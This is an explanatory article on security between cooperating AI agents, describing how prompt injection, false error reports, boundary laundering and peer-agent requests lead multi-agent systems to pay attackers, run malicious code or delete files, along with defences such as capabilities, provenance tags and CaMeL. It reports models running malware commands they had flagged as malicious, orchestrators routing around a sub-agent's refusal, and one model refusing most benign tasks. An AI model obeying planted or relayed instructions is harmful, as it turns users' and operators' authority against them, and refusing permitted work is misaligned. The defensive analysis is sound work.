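# Trust boundaries between cooperating AI agents

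## What a trust boundary is, and why language models blur it

A trust boundary is a point in a computer system where data or requests pass between parties whom the owner trusts to different degrees, so the system should check them there. A bank's login page sits on one, as does a company's mail server, which accepts messages from anybody. Programmers have guarded these boundaries for decades, and their best defences rely on software that keeps the commands it runs separate from the data it handles.

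Language models do not keep instructions and data apart. Many products now join several models, each doing part of a job and passing its results to the next in ordinary prose. Any of those messages can include a sentence that an outsider wrote, so a message between two cooperating AI agents crosses a trust boundary even though it looks internal.

### Agents, and an office assistant made of three

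An agent is a language model that has a goal and can call tools. A tool is a function that does something such as search the web, open a file or send an email. To call a tool, the model writes a request in a fixed format. Ordinary program code runs the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model uses it to decide what to do next. For larger jobs, developers often use several agents. An orchestrator plans the task and assigns its parts, and a sub-agent carries out a part that another agent assigned.

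Suppose an office assistant has three agents: a reader that opens the mail, an orchestrator that plans, and a payer that pays invoices from the company's bank account. An employee asks the assistant to pay this week's invoices. The orchestrator asks the reader which invoices have arrived, the reader reports the suppliers, amounts and account numbers, and the orchestrator tells the payer what to pay.

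One supplier's invoice contains a planted request for payment to a new bank account, which belongs to a thief. The reader summarises the invoice accurately and reports that the supplier has changed banks. The orchestrator relies on the reader for this kind of information, so it passes the new account number to the payer. The payer receives a valid order from the orchestrator, which is authorised to give it, and sends the money.

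The thief didn't need a stolen password or a bug in the company's software. The sentence can also look ordinary, because suppliers do change banks.

Control flow is which actions the system takes and in which order, and data flow is which values pass into those actions. The employee wanted the invoice paid and the payer paid it, so the control flow stayed as planned. The thief changed the data flow by replacing one account number. The thief could also have asked the assistant to mail out the customer list, which would have changed the control flow by adding an action nobody had planned. A defence that fixes the list of actions in advance would prevent that mailing but not the change to the account number.

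### Direct and indirect prompt injection

The planted sentence is a case of prompt injection, a term from 2022. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, defines it as occurring when developers join their own instructions and untrusted content into a single prompt, then treat the model's answer as if a firm boundary had separated the two.

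In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person typing. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* gives the example of Kevin Liu, a Stanford student who got Microsoft's Bing Chat to reveal its hidden instructions by asking for them in the right way.

An attacker can use indirect prompt injection without access to the system, by leaving instructions in content that an agent will read later while working for someone else. Google (2025) lists emails, documents and calendar invites among the content that can carry these instructions. David C describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs, and a candidate who hides text in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The candidate has no access to the system, but the hidden text still steers it. The invoice works in the same way, with money at stake.

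### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

The name suggests a comparison with SQL injection, an attack on databases that is nearly thirty years old. SQL is the language programs use to query most databases. An insecure website copies whatever a visitor types in the "name" box directly into a query. If the visitor types a fragment of SQL instead of a name, the database runs it, and the visitor may be able to read or change everything in the database.

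Programmers prevent this with a prepared query, also called a parameterised query. The program first sends the database a query with a placeholder for the visitor's text, then sends the text separately. Because the database parses the query before receiving the text, it treats it only as a customer name to search for, even if the text looks like code.

A prepared query sends instructions and data to the database through separate channels. A language model has a single input for both. The developer's rules, the employee's request, the text of the invoice and the reader's report all arrive as one sequence of tokens, the fragments of words into which models divide text. The model uses the whole sequence to compute which token is likely to come next. Developers can mark where outside text begins and train a model to give marked text less weight. The marks are tokens in the same sequence, though,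 so they can make a planted sentence less likely to act as an instruction but can't rule it out.

David C concludes from this that there is a good chance nobody will ever fix prompt injection the way prepared queries fixed SQL injection. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, also denies that the problem can be solved once and for all, even though Google sells the product. Both judgements are about today's models, and they do not prove that no future design could have two channels. The practical advice for anyone connecting a model to a bank account now is still to plan for the model to follow a planted instruction some of the time.

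### How often people plant instructions

Planted instructions exist on the public web, but they are rare. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of the October 2025 release of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 known phrasings. Their search covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). Tutorials and news stories about prompt injection contain the same phrases, so the researchers validated the matches, some in groups and others one by one. They confirmed 12,075 of the 27,860 matches. These were on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts, or about eight pages per million addresses.

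Most of them have little in common with the invoice. Site operators planted 80.6 percent themselves, and common aims across the whole collection included keeping AI systems away from content and detecting AI visitors. People writing on someone else's site planted the rest, mostly in listings such as job postings. Their position is closer to that of the thief, who also writes in a place that another party's agent will read.

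Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the planted text works, in 5,200 trials where 13 models summarised web pages. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieved the attacker's goal, peaked at 8 percent for smaller models that received the page as plain text. It fell to between 0.2 and 1.1 percent when the page kept its structural markup. Cues that help a model distinguish between kinds of text therefore reduce successful attacks but do not eliminate them.

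These figures are limited evidence about the risk to an office assistant. Some 54 templates account for 95 percent of the cases, so the trials mostly tested mass-produced text. A search for stock phrases would probably miss a polite sentence about a change of bank, and the archive excludes private mail, where invoices arrive. A separate scan by Google, also of Common Crawl, found 32 percent more planted text in its malicious category in February 2026 than in November 2025. Google gave no absolute count and judged the attempts unsophisticated. It expects the attacks to grow in scale and sophistication, because agents have become more valuable targets and attackers can now automate their work.

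### Older ideas about authority

If a model sometimes follows the wrong instruction, what it has the power to do matters a great deal. Computer security has a long literature on such powers, most of it written well before language models.

The oldest of these rules is least privilege, which dates to Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Each component should hold only the permissions its task needs. The office assistant follows this rule fairly well. The reader cannot access the bank account and the payer cannot open the mail, so an attacker who controls only the reader cannot steal money directly. The theft succeeds because the reader can send messages to the payer, which does have access to the account. Least privilege therefore has to cover what agents can get one another to do, as well as what each can do on its own.

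Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) gives the classic account of one program using another's permissions. About eleven years earlier, users at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into something the machine can execute. They could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics on its own use in a file in a system directory called SYSX, so the operators had given it permission to write to files in that directory. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A user learned the name of the billing file and supplied it as the file for debugging output. The operating system found that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the bills.

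The compiler was a confused deputy, a program that has legitimate authority and is tricked into using it by someone who lacks it. Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds a problem with each. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to keep updating the list. Tymshare did add a command that let a program state whether it was using its own authority or the user's, but some applications turned out to need more than two authorities. In Hardy's view, the fault was that the compiler "serves two masters" and had no way to keep their authority separate.

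The payer is in much the same position. It holds the company's authority over the bank account, but it takes the recipient's account number from text that a stranger wrote. The bank's check confirms that the payer may make payments, but not that the company wants to pay that recipient.

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls the condition that makes this possible ambient authority, meaning authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". The paper compares it to a world with doors but no keys, in which a door opens for anyone entitled to pass. For example, when a program asks the Unix operating system to open a file, it gives the file's name and the system looks up what the program may do. The program never specifies which of its permissions it means to use, or on whose behalf.

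The alternative is a capability token, which both names a resource and grants a right to use it. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary calls a capability an "unforgeable ticket". With capabilities, Hardy's compiler would hold one token for the statistics file, and the user would hand it another for the debugging output. A user without a token for the billing file could not direct output there, because knowing the file's name would no longer be enough. In the office, the payer would have no general power over the company's money, only a token for paying one supplier at one known account. It could not use that token to pay the thief's account.

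Miller and colleagues argue that capability systems can revoke access and limit its spread, contrary to critics who used to object that a holder could pass a token to anybody and the issuer could never take it back. To lend access temporarily, the issuer hands out a token for an intermediary that forwards requests to the real resource, and later tells the intermediary to stop. To limit the spread, the system lets a token travel only between parties that already have access to each other. Miller and colleagues add that nearly all capability systems keep the passing of tokens separate from the passing of ordinary data. This separation is awkward for agents because their messages are text. Anyone who reads a token in a message can copy it, and a model misled by a planted sentence may paste it into a reply. Tokens for agents are safer in the ordinary program code around the models, where no model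 can see or reveal them.

Zero trust is the rule that every request must be authenticated (establishing who is asking) and authorised (deciding whether they may have what they ask for), wherever in the system it comes from. It addresses a different habit, treating everything inside the company network as safe. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), the guidance of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, tells organisations to assume that an attacker is already on the network. It illustrates the problem with an airport, where passengers go through one security check and everyone in the boarding area is then trusted. The guidance calls such an area an "implicit trust zone" and advises making it as small as possible by moving the checks close to whatever they protect.

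An office assistant that checks incoming mail once and then lets its agents talk freely trusts whatever gets past that first check. Zero trust would put a check in front of the paying agent and run it on every payment. The principle extends easily to agents, because Rose and colleagues count applications and other non-human entities among the parties that must prove who they are. But the check is on the requester's identity and rights, and the orchestrator is who it claims to be and is allowed to order payments. The thief's order therefore passes unless the rule for authorising a payment also covers the account number and where it came from.

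### When a colleague's message is both an order and a document

A single agent that reads web pages can at least aim to treat everything on the page as data and take instructions only from the user. This rule is simple and makes sense, though the model may fail to follow it.

The same rule would stop cooperating agents from doing their work. The payer exists to carry out the orchestrator's orders, and the orchestrator has to act on what the reader tells it, such as that an invoice is a duplicate and should not be paid, or that an attachment needs a password from the employee. These requests are legitimate and come from another agent in the system, but they also contain material from outside. When the orchestrator tells the payer to send a certain sum to a certain account, a single sentence can combine the employee's order to pay with a sum and account number that came from whoever wrote the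 invoice.

David C relays a proposal from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of any party whose information it processes. This is excellent advice for an assistant that only sorts mail. Applied literally to the office, it would stop any invoice from being paid, because an orchestrator that had read the supplier's invoice could do only what the supplier can, and suppliers cannot make payments from the company's account. Hardy had a milder form of this problem at Tymshare, where each new restriction on opening files "broke other legitimate programs".

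The opposite policy, trusting whatever another agent sends, let the thief get paid. Experimenters have redirected a whole system of agents with one false error report. They have also found that some models refuse a request from a user but carry out the same request from another agent.

The boundary blurs further when an agent rewrites what it has read. In the invoice, the sentence about the new bank account was visibly part of an outside document. In the reader's summary, the claim appears in the reader's own words alongside its own observations, and the orchestrator can't tell from the text which is which. To preserve the difference, the system has to record it outside the prose. A provenance tag is attached to a value and records where it came from and who may read it. A label is a simpler mark of how trusted a piece of data is (its integrity) or how secret it is (its confidentiality).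 If program code outside the models keeps these marks, the system can still treat the new account number as an outsider's claim after three agents have repeated it.

A policy check, which is ordinary program code outside the model, can then use the mark to allow or deny a proposed action. It might let the payer send money to any account the company already has on file for the supplier, but hold the payment for the employee's approval when the account number came from an email. The code doesn't have to determine whether the sentence was an attack, so it will also hold up honest changes of bank until someone has phoned the supplier.

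## A false error report that redirects the whole system

The thief's invoice changed one account number in a payment that the employee had already ordered. An attacker can do more damage if the planted text changes what the agents decide to do next. In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) planted fake error messages in web pages and files. Systems built with three different frameworks often responded by running the attacker's code. The researchers call this control-flow hijacking.

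### Data and metadata

The attack depends on the difference between data and metadata in the messages that agents send each other. Data is what an agent produces, such as a summary of a web page or a list of invoices. Metadata describes how the work is going, and includes status reports, errors and progress notes. In the office assistant, the reader sends data when it reports how much a supplier is owed, and metadata when it reports that it couldn't open an attachment because the file needs a password.

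An orchestrator can pass data along without letting it affect the plan. For example, the payer needs the sum on the invoice, but the next step is the same whatever the sum is. The orchestrator does use metadata, such as error reports, to plan. If the reader reports that it can't open an attachment, the orchestrator has to decide whether to ask the employee for the password, give the file to another agent or leave the invoice for next week. If it ignored such reports, it would wait for results that were never coming. Forbidding it to act on sub-agents' reports would therefore stop the attack, but it would also remove most of the reason for having an orchestrator.

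Conventional software gets its error reports from a more reliable source. When a program fails to open a file, the operating system returns an error code separately from the file's contents, so nobody can produce a "permission denied" error by typing those words into the file. In a system of language-model agents, a sub-agent describes a web page's contents and any problems with it in the same prose, and both may rest on text that an outsider wrote. The orchestrator hasn't seen the page itself, so it usually has no other evidence of what went wrong.

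### From a web page to running code

The attack starts with a user's harmless request to summarise a web page. The orchestrator gives the job to a sub-agent that can browse the web. Instead of an article, the sub-agent finds what looks like an error message, with a supposed fix that involves running code.

The sub-agent can't run code. It reports that it ran into an error and passes on the suggested fix, which accurately describes what was on the page. To finish the task, the orchestrator assigns the apparent fix to another agent that can run code. That agent carries it out because the order comes from the orchestrator, like all its other orders. The agent is therefore a confused deputy, using its own permissions on behalf of whoever wrote the page.

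Ordinary injection succeeds only if the agent that reads the planted text abandons its task and follows an outsider's instruction, which developers train models not to do. A false error works even if that agent only reports honestly what it read. The orchestrator then receives the text from another agent in the system and turns the report into an order.

The attack needs an agent with dangerous powers somewhere in the system. If no agent can run code, the orchestrator has no agent to give the fix to, and the attacker has to find another use for the agents that remain. But many developers want agents that run code, because writing and testing software is one of the main things they use agents for. Microsoft similarly warns that a tool for building agent prototypes can let an attacker run code on a developer's machine if the tool operates without safeguards.

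### What the experiments found

Triedman and colleagues tested AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, three frameworks for building multi-agent systems, with four language models from 2024. They tried AutoGen with three orchestrators. They ran each variant of the attack ten times and counted how often the system executed the attacker's code. For comparison, they tried ordinary injection with three fixed templates and asked the systems directly to carry out the harmful action.

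Ordinary injection succeeded in 0 to 1 percent of runs. The March 2025 text reports average success rates of 45 to 64 percent for the false error on a web page, but some of these averages don't match the results for individual models. For AutoGen's three orchestrators, the individual results average about 67, 70 and 77 percent for the web attack, and 58, 64 and 58 percent when the hostile text was in a local file. The printed averages appear to swap these two sets. For MetaGPT, the individual results for the web attack average 48.5 percent, while the printed average is 45. The recalculated averages are safer to use, and they are somewhat higher for the web attack than the printed ones.

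With only ten runs per variant, five successes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 24 to 76 percent, so the differences between frameworks could be due to chance. The gap between the false errors and the ordinary injections is much too large to be chance.

The ordinary injections may have been weak, though, because they used fixed templates, which don't adapt to the model as human attackers do. The security company Gray Swan ran a three-week contest in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts at indirect prompt injection against 13 frontier models. The success rate ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and participants kept finding new attacks at a roughly constant rate until the end. These figures aren't directly comparable with the Cornell Tech results, because the models were different and the contest counted an attack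 only if the agent also concealed it. But they suggest that a determined attacker would have beaten the 0 to 1 percent baseline. The false error's advantage over a well-made ordinary injection is therefore probably smaller than the published comparison implies, though still likely to be large on those systems.

### How a refusal gets lost

Some of the systems completed the attack even though one of their sub-agents had refused or flagged the content as unsafe. This is the most worrying result in the study, because developers hope a well-trained model will refuse.

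When an agent works alone, its refusal usually ends the matter because no other agent is there to act. In a system of several agents, a refusal stops only the agent that makes it. The browsing agent may report that the page looks malicious and that it won't continue, but it never had the power to run code. The orchestrator, which is trying to finish a task, can treat this warning like any other problem report and look for another agent that can get past the obstacle. The warning may even help the attacker if it quotes the suggested fix. If the code-running agent sees only the orchestrator's order, it can't know that another agent objected.

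A developer could make refusals binding by having ordinary program code stop the task whenever any agent raises an alarm. False alarms would then stop legitimate work too, and an outsider who only wanted to cause disruption could trigger them on purpose. Acting on an alarm is still safer than acting on an all-clear, because a hijacked agent can report that everything is fine. If the system relaxes its checks when an agent vouches for some content, an attacker can forge that assurance as well.

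Making every agent more suspicious also has drawbacks, because an agent that distrusts other agents' error reports will sometimes distrust accurate ones. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné et al. (2025) tested several defences, including general safety instructions to the agents. The defences reduced the spread of malicious instructions between agents but tended to make the agents worse at working together.

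### A reproduction on another framework

Trail of Bits' *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* (2025) reproduces the Cornell Tech setup in Google's Agent Development Kit, which was not among the original three frameworks. The security company's version has an orchestrator, a web agent and an agent that runs code. The attack takes a slightly different route because agents in Google's kit can hand tasks to each other. The hostile page gets the web agent to pass the code directly to the agent that runs it. Trail of Bits published working demonstrations without success rates, so the reproduction shows that the attack works in another framework but not how often.

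The company also demonstrated a delayed version of the attack. A web page plants a false user preference in the web agent's memory, so that the agent later hands any code it comes across to the code-running agent without asking the user. A different page, which the user opens on another occasion, can then trigger the attack. In another demonstration, the developer has given the web agent a security check that inspects web content, and the attacker gets around it by putting the instruction in the web address that the user pastes in.

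Trail of Bits reasonably describes the attack as a variant of prompt injection, but its separate name is still useful to testers. A developer who tests the web agent alone may find that it never obeys a planted instruction, yet still know little about how the orchestrator will respond to the agent's reports. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) accordingly lists manipulation of the orchestrator's routing as a separate class of attack.

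As a defence, Trail of Bits proposes checks that work independently of any model, placed in the orchestration layer, the software that passes messages and starts agents. Each input would have a provenance tag, which the software would extend as the input moved from agent to agent. Before running any code, the software would examine the whole chain of commands and block it if any step should never happen, such as a web page triggering code execution.

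### Why secure agents can make an insecure system

The language models in the Cornell Tech experiments are old, and a system built in late 2026 may not fail at the same rates. Better models might have solved the problem by becoming harder to fool. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested a stronger safeguard, in which each agent has a structural defence that doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

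The researchers used GPT-5.2 and protected every agent with CaMeL, a design that makes an agent commit to a plan before it reads any outside content. A user asked the system to summarise some job applicants' details and send them to a colleague on Slack. One agent could query the database, another could send messages, and an orchestrator directed both. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the details to an outside address as well.

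The database agent and the orchestrator both followed their plans. The orchestrator's plan was to get the information, have it summarised and put the summary in an order to the messaging agent. That order therefore contained the planted instruction. The messaging agent treats everything in its orders as coming from its user, so it planned both to send the Slack message and to email the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering because content that one agent handles as untrusted data reaches the next as a trusted instruction.

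None of the three agents broke its own rules. CaMeL guarantees that an agent's plan depends only on its user's instruction and other trusted information, a property that Peters-Gill and colleagues call control-flow integrity. A sub-agent's "user" is another agent, and CaMeL doesn't guarantee that this agent's instruction is free of untrusted influence.

They also prove that this gap is general, for systems in which agents call other agents as tools in a tree with the user at the top. Suppose such a system has at least two agents, and one of them, A, has a tool that returns untrusted content. The proof assumes that the agents are flexible enough for some instruction to make an agent use one tool and then put the result into its next call. Because A isn't alone, it has either a sub-agent below it or a parent above it:

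- If A has a sub-agent, some instruction will lead A to use its tool and write the result into an order to the sub-agent, which then makes its plan from that order.
- If A has a parent, the parent can ask A for the content and then send A a second order that includes it. A will now plan from text that it kept away from its planning when the same text came from the tool.

In both cases outside text has influenced a plan, so the system as a whole lacks control-flow integrity even though each agent has it. The proof shows that at least one user instruction exposes the system. It doesn't show how many do, but these systems are largely meant to use one agent's results in the orders given to another.

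### How much the gap matters in practice

Protecting each agent separately still helps a great deal. Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo, a test of prompt injection with 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals. They divided the tools in each setting among several sub-agents under an orchestrator, then ran 949 pairings of a task with an attack goal for every model. The table gives each model's attack success rate with no added defence, with CaMeL in each agent, and with multi-CaMeL, an extension that also protects the messages between agents.

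| Model | No added defence | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, resisted nearly all the attacks without help. This is some evidence that progress in models has reduced the danger, though weaker evidence than the figures suggest. Fable 5 also refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks when no attack was present, so its low attack success rate may partly reflect a general unwillingness to do the work. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that GPT-5.5's zero may reflect the attacks in this benchmark more than the model's resistance, since attackers who adapt have succeeded against every frontier model in a large trial. Flash Lite's low rate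 probably reflects limited ability. It completed only 27.8 percent of the ordinary tasks, and a model that often fails at its user's task will often fail at the attacker's too.

With CaMeL in each agent, the percentages work out to nine successful attacks in 4,745 runs, all of them boundary laundering. Separate protection also stopped the OMNI-Leak attack in all five trials, because the attack needs a database agent to open a private database, which the agent's fixed plan doesn't allow. The benchmark results may understate the risk from the gap between agents, since the benchmark's attacks were written for single agents, before anyone had divided the tools among several. An attacker who knows that the agents are individually protected will target the messages between them.

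### Two channels between agents

Multi-CaMeL closes the gap by giving each call from one agent to another an instruction channel and a data channel. In the applicants example, the orchestrator would use the instruction channel to order the messaging agent to deliver the attached text to the named recipient, and the data channel to pass along the summary. The model that writes the messaging agent's plan receives only the order, and the program that executes the plan fetches the summary when it is time to send it. Code outside the models rejects any order that contains something derived from a tool's output, so the separation doesn't depend on the models following it.

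These protections lower performance on legitimate tasks. On AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks in which an orchestrator directs four sub-agents, protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models. Separating the channels lowered it by another 3.2 points. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, the losses were smaller, at 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most of the loss therefore comes from fixing plans in advance rather than from protecting the handovers.

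Part of that loss is due to metadata. An agent that plans before it sees any results can respond to an error only if its plan already includes a response, so it can't improvise as the orchestrators in the Cornell Tech experiments did when they sent the false fix to be run.

Under multi-CaMeL, a false error can still affect which of the planned steps run. If the orchestrator's plan includes trying a second website when the first one fails, a hostile page can cause that switch by returning a false error, but it can't add a step that runs code. The guarantee also covers only the plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested multi-CaMeL without policy checks, and in that configuration the office assistant would still pay the thief. A developer could add such checks, because multi-CaMeL keeps the provenance tags on values as they pass between agents.

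## Requests refused from a user and accepted from another agent

In the attack that used a false error report, one agent ran the attacker's code because the orchestrator told it to. The same agent might have refused if a person had asked. If models refuse harmful requests from other agents less often than those from people, splitting a job among several agents removes a protection that developers believe they have.

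In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) sent the same harmful command to 18 language models by three routes. Every model carried it out when another agent asked. The experiment shows that a request can succeed through another agent after failing from a user. It is much weaker evidence that models trust other agents more than people, because the counting rule doesn't show how often each route worked and the tests differed in more than who was asking.

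### One command, three routes

In each test, the agent had a terminal, which let it run commands on a computer. The attacker's command would install malware and give the attacker remote control of the machine. Lupinacci and colleagues used the system prompt, a developer's standing instructions to a model, to tell each agent to work "efficiently and securely". They added no other defences because they wanted to know whether the models' own safeguards were enough.

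The command reached the agent in one of these ways:

- The user sent it directly.
- The user asked an innocent question, and the agent came across the command in a document that it looked up to find the answer.
- Another agent in the same system, a peer, passed the command on.

Of the 18 models, 17 (94.4 percent) ran the command when it came from a user, 15 (83.3 percent) when it came from a document, and all 18 when it came from a peer agent. Llama 4 ran it only for a peer, while Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro ran it for a user or a peer but not from a document. With the most effective prompts, the systems attacked through a document or a peer still did their ordinary work correctly every time, so an innocent user would often have noticed nothing.

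Recognising the danger didn't always stop a model. On the user route, five models sometimes identified the command as malicious and ran it anyway.

### What the 100 percent counts

The researchers counted a model as vulnerable if the attack worked at least once in up to 18 runs. They wrote six versions of the malicious prompt, combining two persuasive messages with three forms of the command, and tried each version up to three times.

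This rule can make a modest risk look like a certainty. Suppose a model runs the command in 10 percent of attempts. The chance that it refuses 18 independent attempts in a row is 0.9 to the power of 18, or about 15 percent, so it would count as vulnerable about 85 percent of the time. Around 15 of 18 such models would fail the test. Real attempts aren't fully independent, since a model that refuses a prompt once will probably refuse it again, and this would lower the 85 percent somewhat. The published 100 percent is the share of models that failed at least once, not the attack success rate.

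The paper's appendix gives a result for every model with every prompt, which makes 108 model-prompt pairs for each route. The successes add up to these totals, which may be off by one because one of the paper's summary rates doesn't quite match its detailed results.

| Route | Models with any success | Successful pairs | With the first message | With the second message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | 17 of 18 | 80 of 108 (74%) | 33 of 54 | 47 of 54 |
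| Document | 15 of 18 | 63 of 108 (58%) | 27 of 54 | 36 of 54 |
| Peer | 18 of 18 | 88 of 108 (81%) | 49 of 54 | 39 of 54 |

The models were insecure by every route, and the real success rates were well above 10 percent. One prompt worked on all 18 models when a peer agent sent it, which would be practically impossible if each of the three tries per model had only a 10 percent chance of success.

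However, the peer route led the user route by only eight pairs in 108, a gap that chance could produce. The lead also depends on the message. The peer route did much better with the first message, which stresses urgency and disguises its spelling, but the user route did better with the second, which makes running the command a condition of answering. A general tendency to trust peers should have helped the attacker with both messages.

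Llama 4, Claude 4 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused users most often. These four models ran the command in 6 of 24 pairs when a user asked and in 18 of 24 when a peer agent did. The other 14 models ran it slightly less often for a peer, in 70 of 84 pairs compared with 74 for a user. Singling out the four models with the lowest rates for users exaggerates their rise, because some of those low rates were luck, but a jump from 25 to 75 percent is probably too large for luck alone. Sending the request through a peer seems to have mattered mainly for models whose safeguards worked fairly well against users, which are the models a careful developer would choose.

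Another figure, 82 percent of 17 models, comes from an earlier version of the paper, which gave a single result for each model and route. In that version, 7 of the 17 models ran the command for a user (41.2 percent), 9 from a document (52.9 percent) and 14 for a peer (82.4 percent). The gap between user and peer shrank from 41 percentage points to less than 6 in the revised version, probably because it made more attempts, and with enough attempts nearly every model runs the command by either route. The revised version also dropped one small Llama model and added GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but those substitutions can't account for the change. Claude 4 Sonnet did not run the command by any of the three routes in the earlier version, but in the revised one it ran it for a user with one of the six prompts and for a peer with four.

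Counting rules can also distort low rates. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, tested whether planted text could get 29 hosted models to delete files. The average deletion rate across the same 14,294 trials was 1.21, 12.9 or 20.2 percent, depending on which deletion commands counted. The first version of the paper gave only the lowest figure, and the second version withdrew that presentation.

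### Trust in the sender, or the receiver's job

Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy. In the earlier version of their paper, they argued that the agents' internal structure was the same in all the tests, and that this left trust between agents as the only possible explanation. Their published prompts show that at least two other things changed.

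One difference between the two routes was the receiving agent's job. On the user route, the system prompt described a technical assistant whose users might send text, explanations or commands. On the peer route, it described an assistant that other agents invoke to complete specific operations. A model given the peer-route description may run a command because that is its assigned role, and it might also run the command for a person.

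The wording also differed between the routes. A model that received the command from a user or a document also received the persuasive message around it, and that message's odd spelling or insistence on immediate action is a warning sign that developers train models to detect. The receiving agent on the peer route got only the bare command, so it had fewer warning signs to detect, whoever the sender was. A signature on the message wouldn't have helped, because the calling agent really did send it.

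A further test with restricted tools is also evidence against the idea that agents simply trust their peers. For three of the models, the researchers replaced the terminal with a tool that only checks whether a network address responds, and hid the malicious command behind the address. The attack still worked through a user or a document, but it failed through a peer because the receiving agents extracted the address and ignored the rest. An agent that trusted its peer completely would have passed on everything it received. When the researchers switched to a file search program with an option for running other commands, the attack through a peer worked again on all three models. The attack's success therefore depended heavily on what the tool could do, which is a good reason to apply least privilege to the agent at the end of the chain.

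An experiment could separate trust from role by sending the same model the same command, without the persuasive message, under four conditions. The sender would be either a user or another agent, and the system prompt would describe either a general assistant or an agent that executes what it receives. If compliance rose when only the sender changed from user to agent, the model would be treating other agents differently from users. If it rose only when the system prompt described an executing agent, the role would be the cause. Repeating the four conditions with the persuasive message added would show the effect of the wording. Reliably detecting a difference as small as 74 versus 81 percent would require roughly 500 independent runs per condition.

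Some experiments from 2026 cover parts of this design. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) had one agent make unsafe requests to another and varied which had the higher status. Agents complied more often when the requester outranked them. Since the requester was an agent in both conditions, a general trust in agents can't explain the difference. Some of the requests were mild, such as asking for a dirty joke, so the effect may be different for requests for malware.

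A model's surroundings can also change how it responds to the same request. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compared models on their own with the same models inside agent harnesses, the software that supplies a model's tools and instructions. GPT-5.2 complied with 2 percent of direct harmful requests on its own and with 20, 24 and 72 percent in three of the harnesses. In another harness, STELLA, the rate was about the same or slightly lower. These figures also count a request as successful if any of three runs succeeds, but this rule applied both with and without a harness. The largest increase is far bigger than the gap between user and peer in the Calabria tables.

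Leong found a similar dependence on instructions. In one test, all ten models deleted files after reading a casual request in the agent's stored memory that gave a reason but claimed no authority. The system prompt didn't forbid deletion, and the problem largely disappeared when it did. This is a single-author preprint whose first version was heavily corrected, so it is weak evidence on its own. But it fits the other evidence that models often act on a request because their instructions seem to allow it, without assessing the sender.

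The role therefore explains the Calabria result at least as well as trust in peers does. Developers can change a role more easily than a habit learned in training, by telling the receiving agent which operations it must never perform. But that instruction would still be text in a prompt, which a model may fail to follow.

### When models do rely on other agents

The Calabria experiment can't show whether models trust each other, but *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) measures such trust more directly. It uses a game in which agents can check on their teammates, and defines trust as checking a teammate less often after that teammate has proved reliable. The receiving agents in Calabria had no past experience of the calling agent, so their obedience can't have been trust of this kind.

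*Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) found that models made poor use of a peer's track record when deciding whether to trust it, and relied more on superficial cues in the current conversation. They also tended to accept peers' claims that contradicted their own knowledge. These were factual claims rather than orders to do harm, but an orchestrator that gives up a correct belief because a sub-agent disagrees is easy to mislead.

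Labels alone can change which agent an orchestrator relies on. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave orchestrators four sub-agents, one of which had a risky goal, and varied what the orchestrators could see about them. In one run, a user asked for help freeing disk space, and the orchestrator gave the work to a sub-agent falsely labelled as belonging to the orchestrator's own model family. The sub-agent ran a poisoned cleaning program that deleted every cache directory, and another agent checked the work only afterwards. Across the benchmark, swapping the family labels nearly tripled how often the orchestrator obtained the risky sub-agent's response. Hiding the labels was the most consistently helpful of three defences.

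This comes close to the missing experiment because it can change an agent's apparent identity without changing the model behind it. However, it compares one agent with another, not an agent with a user. Some of the published examples also change the group of models along with the label, which makes those examples harder to interpret.

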